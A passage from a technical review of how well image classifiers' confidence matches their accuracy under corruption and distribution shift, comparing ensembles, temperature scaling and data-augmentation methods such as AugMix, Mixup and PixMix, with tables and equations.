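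The ensemble also had the lowest Brier score at every quartile on both datasets. Its median was 0.299 on CIFAR-10 and 0.667 on ImageNet, compared with 0.425 and 0.733 for the ordinary network. (The paper's formula divides the Brier score by the number of classes, but with 1,000 classes the result could never exceed 0.002, so the printed values must be the undivided multiclass scores.)

Some claims in Ovadia and colleagues' text do not match their printed tables. They write that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling and the last-layer methods. This is true of the ECE, but on ImageNet dropout's Brier score was worse than those of temperature scaling and even the ordinary network at all three quartiles. Dropout's probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies but less useful overall. They also write that last-layer dropout did worse than the ordinary network on corrupted images,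 but the ImageNet table contradicts this.

An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network, so Ovadia and colleagues checked whether size alone explained its advantage. They doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks for CIFAR-10 and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong corruption. Doubling the filters only quadruples the weights of most layers, well short of ten times. But five networks were enough for most of the ensemble's gain, so the check is reasonable.

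### Calibration on clean data as a guide

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on clean test data does not usually carry over to shifted data. Their main evidence is temperature scaling, which gave well-calibrated probabilities on clean and mildly corrupted images. As corruption became more severe, its ECE rose steeply and exceeded that of ensembles.

Their other datasets support the conclusion. Ensembles held up best on corrupted photographs and on most of the other tests, but not on every dataset by every measure. On handwritten digits that they rotated or shifted, SVI had the lowest accuracy on the clean test set but the best Brier scores once the shift was large. On a dataset of advertising clicks, they created a shift by replacing some of the input values at random. The ordinary network's median ECE was then 9.7 points. Temperature scaling raised it to 11.3, while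 the ensemble's was 10.0 and dropout's was 8.5. The ensemble still had the lowest median Brier score.

Minderer and colleagues compared architectures instead of methods and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They released calibration measurements for 180 models from 16 families, but their paper concentrates on seven families, five of which appear in its ImageNet-C results. They measured ECE with 100 bins of equal size. When they fitted a temperature on some of the ImageNet photographs, they left the corrupted copies of those photographs out of the test.

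Classification error and ECE generally rose with corruption severity in every family, but ECE rose more slowly for the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer than for the convolutional families. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images. Under strong corruption, this trend reversed in most families, especially after temperature scaling.

Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture is a major cause of the calibration differences between model families, while the amount of pretraining data does not seem to be. They compared versions of one ResNet pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and after temperature scaling its ECE on clean ImageNet was 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points. A family of ResNets with large-scale supervised pretraining was also still worse calibrated than the Vision Transformers at a given accuracy. However, these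 comparisons used clean images, and the families also differ in their training recipes, so the role of architecture under corruption is still a conjecture.

They also found that more accurate models were better calibrated on three natural shifts: a newly collected ImageNet test set, the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, and photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The models that best combined accuracy and calibration on clean ImageNet also did so on the shifted sets.

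Part of this correlation must be arithmetic, because a model with a 60% error rate has far more room for overconfidence than one with a 20% error rate. Minderer and colleagues also warn that the number of bins matters, because the correlation between ECE and classification error on clean images changed sign when they went from 15 bins to 5,000. Each bin then held only eight predictions, and noise inflated the ECE of the less accurate models most.

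Their result does not contradict the 2019 result from Ovadia and colleagues, who kept the architecture fixed and changed how the network produced its probabilities. Temperature scaling can correct calibration error on clean images without changing how the network responds to noise, but that response also varies between architecture families. A well-calibrated architecture could therefore stay well calibrated while a recalibrated network does not.

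### Sixteen encoders on satellite images

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested this more hopeful view in *Beyond Accuracy*, and the results were poor. They compared 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for another program to use. Eight had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its output for each of four datasets. They then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five severities.

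The two groups performed similarly on clean images. The satellite encoders had a mean accuracy of 84.7% and an ECE of 3.4 points, and the encoders trained on ordinary photographs had 83.9% and 3.8 points. At severity 3 of the cloud corruption, the ECE was 40.0 points for the satellite encoders and 24.1 for the photograph encoders. Lehmann and colleagues also report the mean confidence minus the accuracy, the quantity in the lower bound above. It was positive for almost every encoder and grew with severity.

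To see whether clean results predicted corrupted ones, they used Kendall's τ to compare the two rankings of the sixteen encoders, which form 120 pairs. Kendall's τ is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree and disagree on equally many pairs, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy and accuracy under cloud, severity 3 | 0.39 | about 83 |
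| Clean accuracy and ECE under cloud, severity 3 | 0.27 | about 76 |
| Clean ECE and ECE under cloud, severity 3 | 0.07 | about 64 |
| Clean ECE and ECE under cloud, severity 5 | 0.04 | about 62 |
| ECE under cloud, severity 3 and severity 5 | 0.72 | about 103 |

Calibration on clean images was hardly better than chance at predicting which of two encoders would be better calibrated under cloud. Under sensor noise, even the accuracy rankings on clean and corrupted images no longer agreed, with a τ of 0.05 at severity 3 and −0.13 at severity 5. Each value is imprecise with only 16 encoders, but agreement declined with severity under all three corruptions.

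Clean and corrupted calibration may be related despite the low τ for calibration. Three of the four test sets have only about 1,000 images, and in simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting even a two-point error took more than 10,000. If the clean errors of most encoders differ by a point or less, their clean ranking is largely noise and can't predict their ranking under corruption. Another possible reason for the low τ is that the encoders in this study had only a linear classifier on top, whereas most of the models that Minderer and colleagues tested had been trained or fine-tuned as a whole on ImageNet. Whatever the reason, a clean test set of ordinary size won't identify the encoder with the best calibration under cloud, but testing at one severity does provide a good deal of information about calibration at another.

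*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* tests whether calibration on the original data predicts how much accuracy a network will lose on corrupted images. The study covers three convolutional architectures trained on CIFAR-10 with many different settings. Averaged over these settings, the rank correlation between calibration measures and the drop from training accuracy to CIFAR-10-C accuracy was 0.355 for one architecture and below 0.1 for the other two.

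The study also tested ways to choose the run with the smallest drop in accuracy, scoring each choice from 0 (the best available run) to 1 (the worst). Choosing by lowest ECE scored 0.206, better than choosing at random (0.394) but no better than choosing by accuracy on clean validation images (0.178). These scores, which the study calls exploratory, also cover a related suite of image sequences. They measure lost accuracy, not calibration on the corrupted images.

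### Real fog, rain and night

Earlier evidence from real bad weather also conflicts with the idea that accuracy and calibration improve together. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that assign a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. The networks were trained on street scenes from European cities, mostly in good weather, and tested on scenes from India and on a second set taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

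From the original test scenes to the bad-weather ones, segmentation error roughly doubled for the newer architectures, both transformers and ConvNeXt, and tripled for older ResNet models. But the ECE of every model, old or new, rose to about 40 times the lowest ECE on the original scenes. That factor is so large partly because the lowest ECE must have been only around half a point, given that the bad-weather ECEs were about 16 to 22 points.

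De Jorge and colleagues contrast this with the findings of Minderer and colleagues and suggest that trends in classification need not hold for segmentation. The difference could also come from using real weather instead of synthetic corruption. Their study can't separate these explanations because it changed the task and the kind of shift together. It shows that a network's predictions can become much more robust while its confidence remains as unreliable as before.

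### Underconfident networks and vision-language models

Hekler and colleagues found that several newer pretrained models had a substantially lower ECE on ImageNet-C than on clean ImageNet, whereas the ECE of older models rose as expected. The newer models tended to be underconfident on clean images, and corruption brought them close to calibration or made them slightly overconfident. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts.

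ConvNeXt's underconfidence on clean images explains at least part of this. Its clean accuracy was 86.2% and its ECE was 9.4 points, so its mean confidence was about 77%. If corruption lowered its accuracy by 25 points and its confidence by 16, the two would be almost equal. ConvNeXt remained underconfident, so its accuracy can't have fallen more than about nine points further than its confidence. In the invented example at the start of this section, accuracy fell 18 points further than confidence.

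ConvNeXt's confidence may fall appropriately as corruption lowers its accuracy, or it may have started so low that the loss of accuracy caused little overconfidence. ECE alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but mean confidence and accuracy at each severity can. The difference matters because raising the model's confidence to correct its underconfidence on clean images also removes the margin that limits overconfidence on corrupted ones.

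Lehmann and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that averages over many possible functions. The change roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have both an internal confidence, given by the probabilities they compute, and a written confidence, which is the number they write when asked how sure they are. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) tested the written confidence of three models under Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression. It left out zoom and motion blur because those can change what a picture means. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the corruptions became more severe, and the models were overconfident.

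*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares both kinds of confidence on the same predictions in two small models. The internal probabilities contained information about errors that the written confidence did not. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE under mild degradation but raised it in severe low light, probably because the temperature that suited the better images was wrong for the dark ones. The paper argues instead that temperature scaling cannot create a signal that separates right from wrong answers. That is true, but a missing signal would not by itself raise the ECE, since even a constant confidence can be calibrated.

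Accuracy can even improve while a model's probabilities get worse. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions about images with 19 types of corruption at five severities. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, but the models also spread their probability less sensibly over the options, and some became more confident in wrong answers. Sui and colleagues chose questions on which corruption changed the predictions, so these effects are probably rarer on ordinary questions.

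### Which corruptions do the most damage

Most studies average over corruption types or plot only the spread, so there is little evidence on calibration for each type. The satellite study, where mean accuracy on clean images was 84%, has the clearest comparison.

| Corruption | Mean accuracy, severity 3 | Mean accuracy, severity 5 | ECE at severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% | below 20 points for 13 of 16 encoders |
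| Cloud | 34% | 15% | above 20 points for 15 of 16 |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% | above 60 points for 7 of 16 |

The corruptions rank in the same order for accuracy and calibration, with blur doing the least harm to both and noise the most. The lower bound implies this if confidence hardly changes. An encoder whose accuracy falls from 84% to 15% while its confidence stays at 84% has a calibration error of at least 69 points.

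Severity levels are not comparable across corruption types, so the table cannot show that noise is worse for calibration than cloud at the same accuracy. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), severe darkening lowered the mean accuracy of nine vision-language models by 1.6 points, while mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1. In the satellite study, mean accuracy was 15% both under noise at severity 3 and under cloud at severity 5, where the encoders' ECE ranged from 32 to 82 points. A fair comparison of corruption types would compare each encoder's calibration error under conditions matched on accuracy, like these two.

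Other results also suggest that noise is especially harmful. *SwordBench* (2026) measured CLIP's accuracy on 19 ImageNet-C corruptions and found that only Gaussian and shot noise lowered it consistently across versions of the model. The sensitivity to high-frequency patterns that Hendrycks and colleagues found may be part of the reason, since pixel noise contains strong high frequencies and blur removes them. However, this sensitivity accounts only for the lost accuracy, not the calibration error.

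Lehmann and colleagues looked for the cause inside the encoders, using a similarity score that is 1 when a set of images keeps the same arrangement in the encoder's output after corruption. The score averaged about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for those trained on ordinary photographs. They hypothesize that if the output hardly changes, the classifier on top receives nothing that would lower its confidence. The satellite encoders also made more of the most worrying errors, which were wrong predictions made with over 90% confidence when the output had moved more than usual. These made up about 14% of their predictions, compared with 6% for the other group.

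The evidence for this mechanism is a correlation across encoders, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, does not fit it. Its output was stable under corruption, but it had the fewest errors of this kind. Training on ordinary photographs also often includes blurred and recoloured copies, which may teach an encoder to react to them. The two groups also differ in architecture and size.

Corruption still made confidence scores less useful in practice. Lehmann and colleagues tested a rule like the one used by the clinic with the worn scanner, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions. As severity rose, the gain in accuracy on the remaining predictions shrank to about zero, and for a few encoders accuracy fell slightly.

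### Can a good model expect to be miscalibrated?

Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, objects to Ovadia and colleagues' interpretation of their results. His argument concerns ensembles and dropout, which average the predictions of many different networks. If we assume that one of these networks is right but we don't know which, the averaged probabilities should usually be miscalibrated.

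Suppose an ensemble gives equal weight to two networks and classifies 1,000 foggy images. The networks agree on the class of every image, but one has 90% confidence and the other has 50%, so the ensemble has 70%. If the first network's probabilities are correct, about 900 predictions are right and the ensemble is underconfident by 20 points. If the second network's probabilities are correct, about 500 predictions are right and the ensemble is overconfident by 20 points. The ensemble therefore has a calibration error of about 20 points even though it includes a network with the correct probabilities. Its calibration error would be zero if 700 predictions were right, but then both networks' confidence would be wrong.

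Gopal therefore proposes a posterior predictive check. It picks one ensemble member at random, draws artificial labels for all the images from that member's probabilities, and computes the ECE of the ensemble's averaged prediction on these labels. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECE values expected under the ensemble. The ensemble passes if its ECE on the real labels lies within this range.

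Gopal recalibrated the CIFAR-10 ensembles and dropout networks from the 2019 benchmark, then applied the check to them on all 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Under zoom blur, the ECE grew considerably with severity but stayed within the expected range. He concludes that a rising ECE does not prove that a model's uncertainty estimates fail to reflect the limits of what it has learned.

Gopal's argument is sound and corrects a common inference, but it applies only to models that represent uncertainty about which network is right. A single network predicts one set of frequencies, and Gopal accepts calibration error as a test of those. His objection therefore does not affect this section's results for ordinary networks.

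The error can still cause harm. The clinic acts on the averaged 70%, and if only 500 of the 1,000 predictions are right, it has 500 mistakes instead of the 300 it planned for. The check can warn the clinic that the ensemble's mistakes may all go in the same direction, so it should prepare for 100 or 500 mistakes rather than a number close to 300. Gopal accepts that a low calibration error can still be a goal.

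Gopal's rule for passing is also lenient. A model passes if the real ECE lies anywhere between the smallest and largest simulated values, and running more simulations can only widen that range. Networks that disagree widely with one another pass easily because almost any real ECE falls within their range. Gopal also reports the width of the simulated distribution and prefers models with a narrow one, but the width does not affect which models pass. Even under this rule, the models could not account for the shift under some corruptions, including shot noise and Gaussian noise.

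## Training methods that limit calibration error on corrupted images

A network's mean overconfidence cannot exceed its error rate, so a training method can reduce overconfidence on corrupted images by making the network either less often wrong or less confident in its mistakes. Most methods researchers have tested are forms of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Published tables seldom separate the two effects, but comparing calibration error with classification error gives a rough idea of each.

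### How AugMix alters an image

AugMix, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, makes each altered copy as follows.

1. **Build three chains.** For each chain, the program picks one to three operations at random, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels, and applies them in turn to the original photograph. The strength is also random, so one rotation may be 2° and the next −15°.
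2. **Mix the chains.** It draws three positive weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution and averages the three results pixel by pixel. With the default setting, every such set of weights is equally likely.
3. **Mix in the original.** It draws a number $m$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, which is uniform by default, and blends the result with the untouched photograph.

With $w_i$ for the weights, the altered image is

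$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}})$$

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $m$ is 0.4, the original makes up 40% of the new image and the chains make up 30%, 18% and 12%. Blending short chains keeps the new image close to the original, whereas a long chain of operations produces variety but can make the picture unrecognisable.

### The consistency loss

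The program makes two altered copies of every training image. The network classifies all three versions, giving the probability vectors $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p_{\text{orig}}; p_1; p_2)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual cross-entropy for the true label $y$ and λ sets the weight of the second term. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three vectors disagree. With $M$ for their average,

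$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl(\text{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,M] + \text{KL}[p_1\,\|\,M] + \text{KL}[p_2\,\|\,M]\bigr)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. JS is zero if the three vectors are identical and is at most ln 3, about 1.1. This upper limit prevents a single badly distorted copy from dominating the training.

Only the prediction on the original image is compared with the label, and the copies affect the loss only through their agreement with the original. This might limit the network's confidence. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one, "dog", 98% on the original but only 80% and 62% on the copies, for a divergence of 0.080. Lowering the confidence on the original to 90% would reduce the divergence to 0.039 but raise the cross-entropy from 0.020 to 0.105. The total loss would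 be lower at 90% for any λ above about 2.1.

That explanation is a conjecture. Its obvious weakness is that the divergence is also zero if the network is 98% confident on all three versions, and the total loss is then even lower. The consistency term therefore limits confidence only where the network cannot learn to recognise the copies reliably.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how the mixing and the consistency loss each affected accuracy, but not how each affected calibration. On CIFAR-10-C, a Wide ResNet had an error rate of 26.9% with ordinary training, 13.1% with the mixing alone and 11.2% with both the mixing and the consistency loss.

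### Calibration results on CIFAR-10-C

The results below are percentages averaged over four convolutional architectures. CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area. Adversarial training trains the network on images with small changes chosen to fool it.

| Training | Clean: classification error | Clean: RMS calibration error | Corrupted: classification error | Corrupted: RMS calibration error |
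|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4 | 5.7 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 4.7 | 30.2 | 22.5 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 4.2 | 30.3 | 19.6 |
| AutoAugment | 5.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 17.4 |
| Adversarial | 17.3 | 11.0 | 27.2 | 11.9 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 13.9 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 3.6 | 12.5 | 8.5 |

AugMix has the lowest calibration error in both conditions, and its calibration error on corrupted images is little more than a third of the ordinary networks'. Much of this reduction probably comes from better accuracy. On corrupted images, the ordinary networks have 0.79 points of RMS calibration error for each point of classification error. At the same ratio, AugMix's classification error of 12.5% would give an RMS calibration error of 9.9%, not far above the actual 8.5%. This is only a rough guide, since the two errors need not be proportional.

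Adversarial training and Mixup, by contrast, have classification errors on corrupted images much closer to those of ordinary networks. Their RMS calibration errors are about half those of ordinary networks, so they must be less confident in their mistakes. Both methods also have high calibration errors on clean images. With adversarial training, the RMS error barely changes under corruption, from 11.0% to 11.9%, but that hardly makes the method robust, since its classification error on clean images is three times that of ordinary training.

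The benefit of AugMix also varies with the architecture. It cut the RMS error on corrupted images from 21.2% to 5.2% for an all-convolutional network, but only from 16.4% to 8.3% for a ResNeXt. With ordinary training, a Wide ResNet and the ResNeXt had almost the same classification error (26.9% and 27.5%) but very different RMS errors (27.6% and 16.4%).

For the comparison in the later PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained AugMix without the consistency loss, because the loss needs at least three times the memory per batch. AugMix still lowered the RMS calibration error of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C by 59%, from 22.7% to 9.4%. In the AugMix paper, the full method lowered the error of a Wide ResNet by 68%, from 27.6% to 8.7%. Most of the calibration gain evidently does not depend on the consistency loss. The two networks differ in width and training, so the difference of nine percentage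 points between the two reductions does not isolate what the loss adds.

### ImageNet-C and ensembles

For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and colleagues plot the RMS calibration error of a ResNet-50 against corruption severity instead of tabulating it. They report that AugMix gave much better calibrated predictions than ordinary training as severity rose. With AugMix and ensembles combined, the RMS error stayed "remarkably steady" under severe corruption even though the classification error kept rising.

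A steady RMS calibration error does not guarantee that confidence follows accuracy, because the error could stay the same while a model goes from underconfident on clean images to overconfident on severely corrupted ones.

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) tested ensembles on the CIFAR suites in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*. They used deep ensembles of four separately trained Wide ResNets, and BatchEnsemble, a variant that needs less compute and memory because its four members share most of their weights. The table shows ECE in percentage points, so its values are not comparable with the RMS errors above. CAMixup is their modification of Mixup.

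| Ensemble | Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Ordinary | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.1 | 13.8 |
| | AugMix | 0.6 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| | Mixup | 6.2 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| | CAMixup | 1.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| BatchEnsemble | Ordinary | 1.8 | 12.9 | 2.8 | 19.1 |
| | AugMix | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| | Mixup | 6.4 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| | CAMixup | 1.2 | 9.7 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

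Adding AugMix to an ensemble cut the ECE on corrupted images by at least half in all four comparisons. On clean CIFAR-100, however, the deep ensemble's ECE rose from 2.1 to 5.1 points in Wen and colleagues' figures, an exception to their claim that AugMix can be combined with ensembles without any calibration problem.

### Why Mixup looks better on corrupted images

Mixup blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

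$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the weight in AugMix's loss. A blend of 70% dog photograph and 30% ship photograph has the label "70% dog, 30% ship". In the AugMix paper, Mixup's RMS calibration error was higher on clean images (13.9% on average) than on corrupted ones (11.4%) for all four architectures.

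The usual explanation is that networks trained on such soft labels are underconfident on clean images, and that corruption then lowers their accuracy towards their confidence. This cannot be confirmed from the AugMix table, because RMS error does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, but the table's other columns make it likely. The Mixup networks have a clean error rate of 5.2%, so their average confidence can exceed their accuracy by at most 5.2 points. Overconfidence could therefore produce an RMS error of 13.9% only if it were concentrated in a small share of the predictions. Underconfidence produces it easily, for example if a network is right 95% of the time with a confidence of 81%.

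To test whether models were overconfident or underconfident, Wen and colleagues compared accuracy with confidence across the confidence scale for four Wide ResNet models on clean CIFAR-100: a single network and a BatchEnsemble, each with and without Mixup. Only the two trained with Mixup were underconfident. On corrupted images, they found that models tended towards overconfidence as severity increased. These results directly support both halves of the explanation, although they come from different networks than those in the AugMix table.

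Soft labels are the likely cause. In Wen and colleagues' version, λ is uniform, so when the two images belong to different classes, the larger share of the label averages 75%. The network therefore rarely sees a training image whose label puts nearly all its weight on one class. To check whether blending the images matters, Wen and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which leaves the images unchanged but moves a fixed part of each label from the true class to the others. Label smoothing also worsened the calibration of ensembles on clean CIFAR-10, especially when it moved 20% or more of the label.

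Mixup does not always show this reversal. In the PixMix paper, its RMS calibration error was nearly the same on clean CIFAR-10 (12.5%) and CIFAR-10-C (12.1%). Under corruption, it rose from 10.5% to 13.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.8% to 7.3% on ImageNet.

### Mixup in an ensemble, and a correction

Ensembles make Mixup's underconfidence worse. If $p_k^{(j)}$ is the probability that member $j$ of an ensemble of $J$ networks gives to class $k$, then

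$$\max_k \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} p_k^{(j)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \max_k p_k^{(j)}$$

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the average confidence of its members. Suppose one member gives dog 80% and wolf 20%, and another gives dog 40% and wolf 60%. The members' average confidence is 70%, but the ensemble predicts dog with 60% confidence. Averaging never raises confidence, and it usually raises accuracy. This improves calibration if the members are overconfident but worsens it if they are already underconfident. In the table above, Mixup raised the clean ECE of every ensemble by 4.6 to 7.3 points.

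CAMixup (confidence-adjusted Mixup) applies Mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. After each pass through the training data, it computes the accuracy and mean confidence for each class on 2,500 held-out images. If a class's accuracy is higher than its confidence, CAMixup turns Mixup off for that class during the next pass. On CIFAR-10, Mixup was active in less than 10% of the passes for easy classes such as cars and ships, and in more than 80% for cats and dogs.

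With BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10, CAMixup lowered ECE on clean images to 1.2 points, from 6.4 with Mixup, while accuracy stayed between 96.9% and 97.0%. Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the debiased estimator and got the same ranking of methods.

When CAMixup removed the margin of underconfidence that Mixup produces, BatchEnsemble's ECE rose only from 9.3 to 9.7 points on CIFAR-10-C and from 8.8 to 8.9 on CIFAR-100-C. A larger rise would be expected if Mixup helped only by providing that margin, so it may also teach the network to lower its confidence on corrupted images. But these figures are averages over 75 conditions. CAMixup may have improved calibration under mild corruption and increased overconfidence under severe corruption, with little effect on the average.

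On CIFAR-10-C, CAMixup cut the deep ensemble's ECE from 8.0 to 4.4 points, while accuracy on the corrupted images hardly changed (83.3% and 83.0%). Since CAMixup is meant to raise confidence, the Mixup ensemble was probably still underconfident on many corrupted images. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that CAMixup does not fully fix the calibration of deep ensembles. They judge that AugMix calibrates these ensembles best on both clean and corrupted images. That holds on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100-C, AugMix combined with CAMixup had a lower ECE than AugMix alone (5.9 against 6.7 points).

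### PixMix

PixMix blends training photographs with pictures that belong to no class. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are artificial images that strongly activate particular units of a neural network. They chose these images because, unlike random noise, they have complex structure.

The program starts with the photograph half the time and with an altered version of it otherwise. It then mixes the image for a random number of rounds, up to four. In each round, it combines the current image with either a newly altered copy of the photograph or a picture from the collection, by adding or multiplying the pixel values with random weights. The final image keeps the original photograph's label. A typical image goes through about two operations, compared with up to nine in AugMix.

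On CIFAR-10-C, PixMix lowered the RMS error from 22.7% to 3.7%, and on CIFAR-100-C from 31.2% to 8.1%. AugMix without the consistency loss reached 9.4% and 18.8%, respectively. Better accuracy explains only part of PixMix's gain on CIFAR-10-C. The ordinary network had 0.86 points of RMS error per point of classification error. At that ratio, PixMix's classification error of 9.5% would give an RMS error of 8.2%, more than twice the actual 3.7%.

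For ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for 90 passes through the data with each method. SIN expands the training set with copies of its photographs in the styles of paintings. All figures below are percentages, and the last four columns are RMS calibration errors.

| Training | mCE | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.2 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 20.7 | 19.7 |
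| Cutout | 76.9 | 3.8 | 11.1 | 17.1 | 14.6 |
| Mixup | 72.7 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 44.6 |
| CutMix | 77.8 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 43.5 |
| AutoAugment | 73.8 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 12.6 |
| AugMix | 71.0 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| SIN | 70.9 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 16.2 |
| PixMix | 65.8 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 11.0 |

PixMix halved the calibration error on ImageNet-C, but SIN's error was within 0.2 points of PixMix's. PixMix's lead is much larger on ImageNet-C-bar, where its error is less than half that of any other method. However, ImageNet-C-bar includes artificial patterns such as plasma and sine waves, which may resemble fractals more than fog or blur does.

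The smallest differences in the clean column mean little. If each bin held 100 predictions, noise alone could produce an RMS calibration error of up to 4.2 points in a perfectly calibrated network with PixMix's clean classification error of 22.6%. PixMix's measured error is 3.6 points, so it might be close to perfectly calibrated on clean images.

Mixup's RMS error on ImageNet-R is 44.6%, more than twice that of ordinary training, although the two networks have similar classification errors (62.3% for Mixup and 63.8% for ordinary training). This time the Mixup network was much more likely overconfident than underconfident. It was right on 37.7% of the pictures, so even with zero confidence it would have been underconfident by only 37.7 points on average. CutMix, which also mixes labels, had almost the same problem. The paper does not explain why these two methods do so badly on paintings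 and cartoons but reasonably well on corrupted photographs.

### When calibration and accuracy part ways

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained variants of PixMix on CIFAR-100. These are their results on the corrupted images, in percent:

| Variant | Classification error | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Full PixMix | 30.5 | 8.1 |
| Mixes only with altered copies of the photograph | 34.1 | 15.5 |
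| Mixes only with fractals and feature visualizations | 31.1 | 6.0 |
| Mixes with feature visualizations of the network in training | 31.4 | 12.7 |

The last two variants differ by 0.3 points in classification error, but one has more than twice the calibration error of the other. The variant that mixes only with the picture collection is slightly less accurate than full PixMix but better calibrated.

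The choice of pictures has a similar effect. Using only feature visualizations gave a classification error of 30.3% and an RMS calibration error of 9.9%. Using only fractals gave a higher classification error, 32.3%, but a lower RMS calibration error, 8.7%.

Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to spread its probability evenly on unrelated images, shows even more clearly that calibration can improve without accuracy improving. In the full CIFAR-100 results, its classification error on corrupted images was 50.3%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary training. Its RMS calibration error was 13.8%, compared with 31.2%, because the network was far less confident in its mistakes. A summary table in the same paper gives 51.5% and 15.2% for Outlier Exposure, which does not change the conclusion.

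The picture collection may affect calibration through the difficulty of the training images. Guo and colleagues found that overconfidence builds up once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly. Blending in fractals makes the images harder to classify and might postpone that stage. This is a conjecture, and it does not explain why feature visualizations of the network in training, which should be harder still, gave worse calibration.

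### Losses that target calibration

Another approach leaves the images alone and adds a term to the loss that penalises miscalibration. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, divide the predictions in each training batch by whether they are right and whether the network is certain. A prediction counts as certain if the entropy of its probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, is below a threshold. With $n_{AC}$ for accurate and certain predictions, $n_{AU}$ for accurate and uncertain ones, and $n_{IC}$ and $n_{IU}$ for the corresponding inaccurate ones, their extra loss is

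$$\text{AvUC} = \log\left(1 + \frac{n_{AU} + n_{IC}}{n_{AC} + n_{IU}}\right)$$

If 85 of 100 predictions are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, the loss is about 0.16. In practice, smooth weights replace the counts so that gradient descent can minimize the loss. Krishnan and Tickoo added this loss to stochastic variational inference and report better calibration under distribution shift than existing methods.

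They write that the AvUC loss reaches zero only if the network's uncertainty is perfectly calibrated, but this is not the kind of calibration that the RMS error measures. Suppose a network has 70% confidence whenever it is right and 40% whenever it is wrong, and the entropy threshold lies between the two groups. The AvUC loss is then zero, even though the network is underconfident by 30 points on its right answers and overconfident by 40 on its wrong ones. The loss rewards separating right from wrong answers, which is what refinement measures.

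Karandikar, Cain and colleagues found in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* that the AvUC loss produced badly calibrated networks without variational inference. They suspect that the loss's smooth weights are the cause. A wrong but certain prediction adds to the loss in proportion to one minus its confidence, so the network can reduce the loss by becoming more confident in its mistake. When they stopped training from adjusting confidence through these weights, the networks were calibrated.

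They propose a smoother version of AvUC and also a loss based on the binned calibration error itself. Ordinary bins are a poor guide for gradient descent because a small change in confidence either leaves a prediction in its bin or moves it abruptly to the next. Karandikar and colleagues therefore let each prediction belong partly to several bins. With $\xi_j$ for the centre of bin $j$, the share of a prediction with confidence $c$ that belongs to it is

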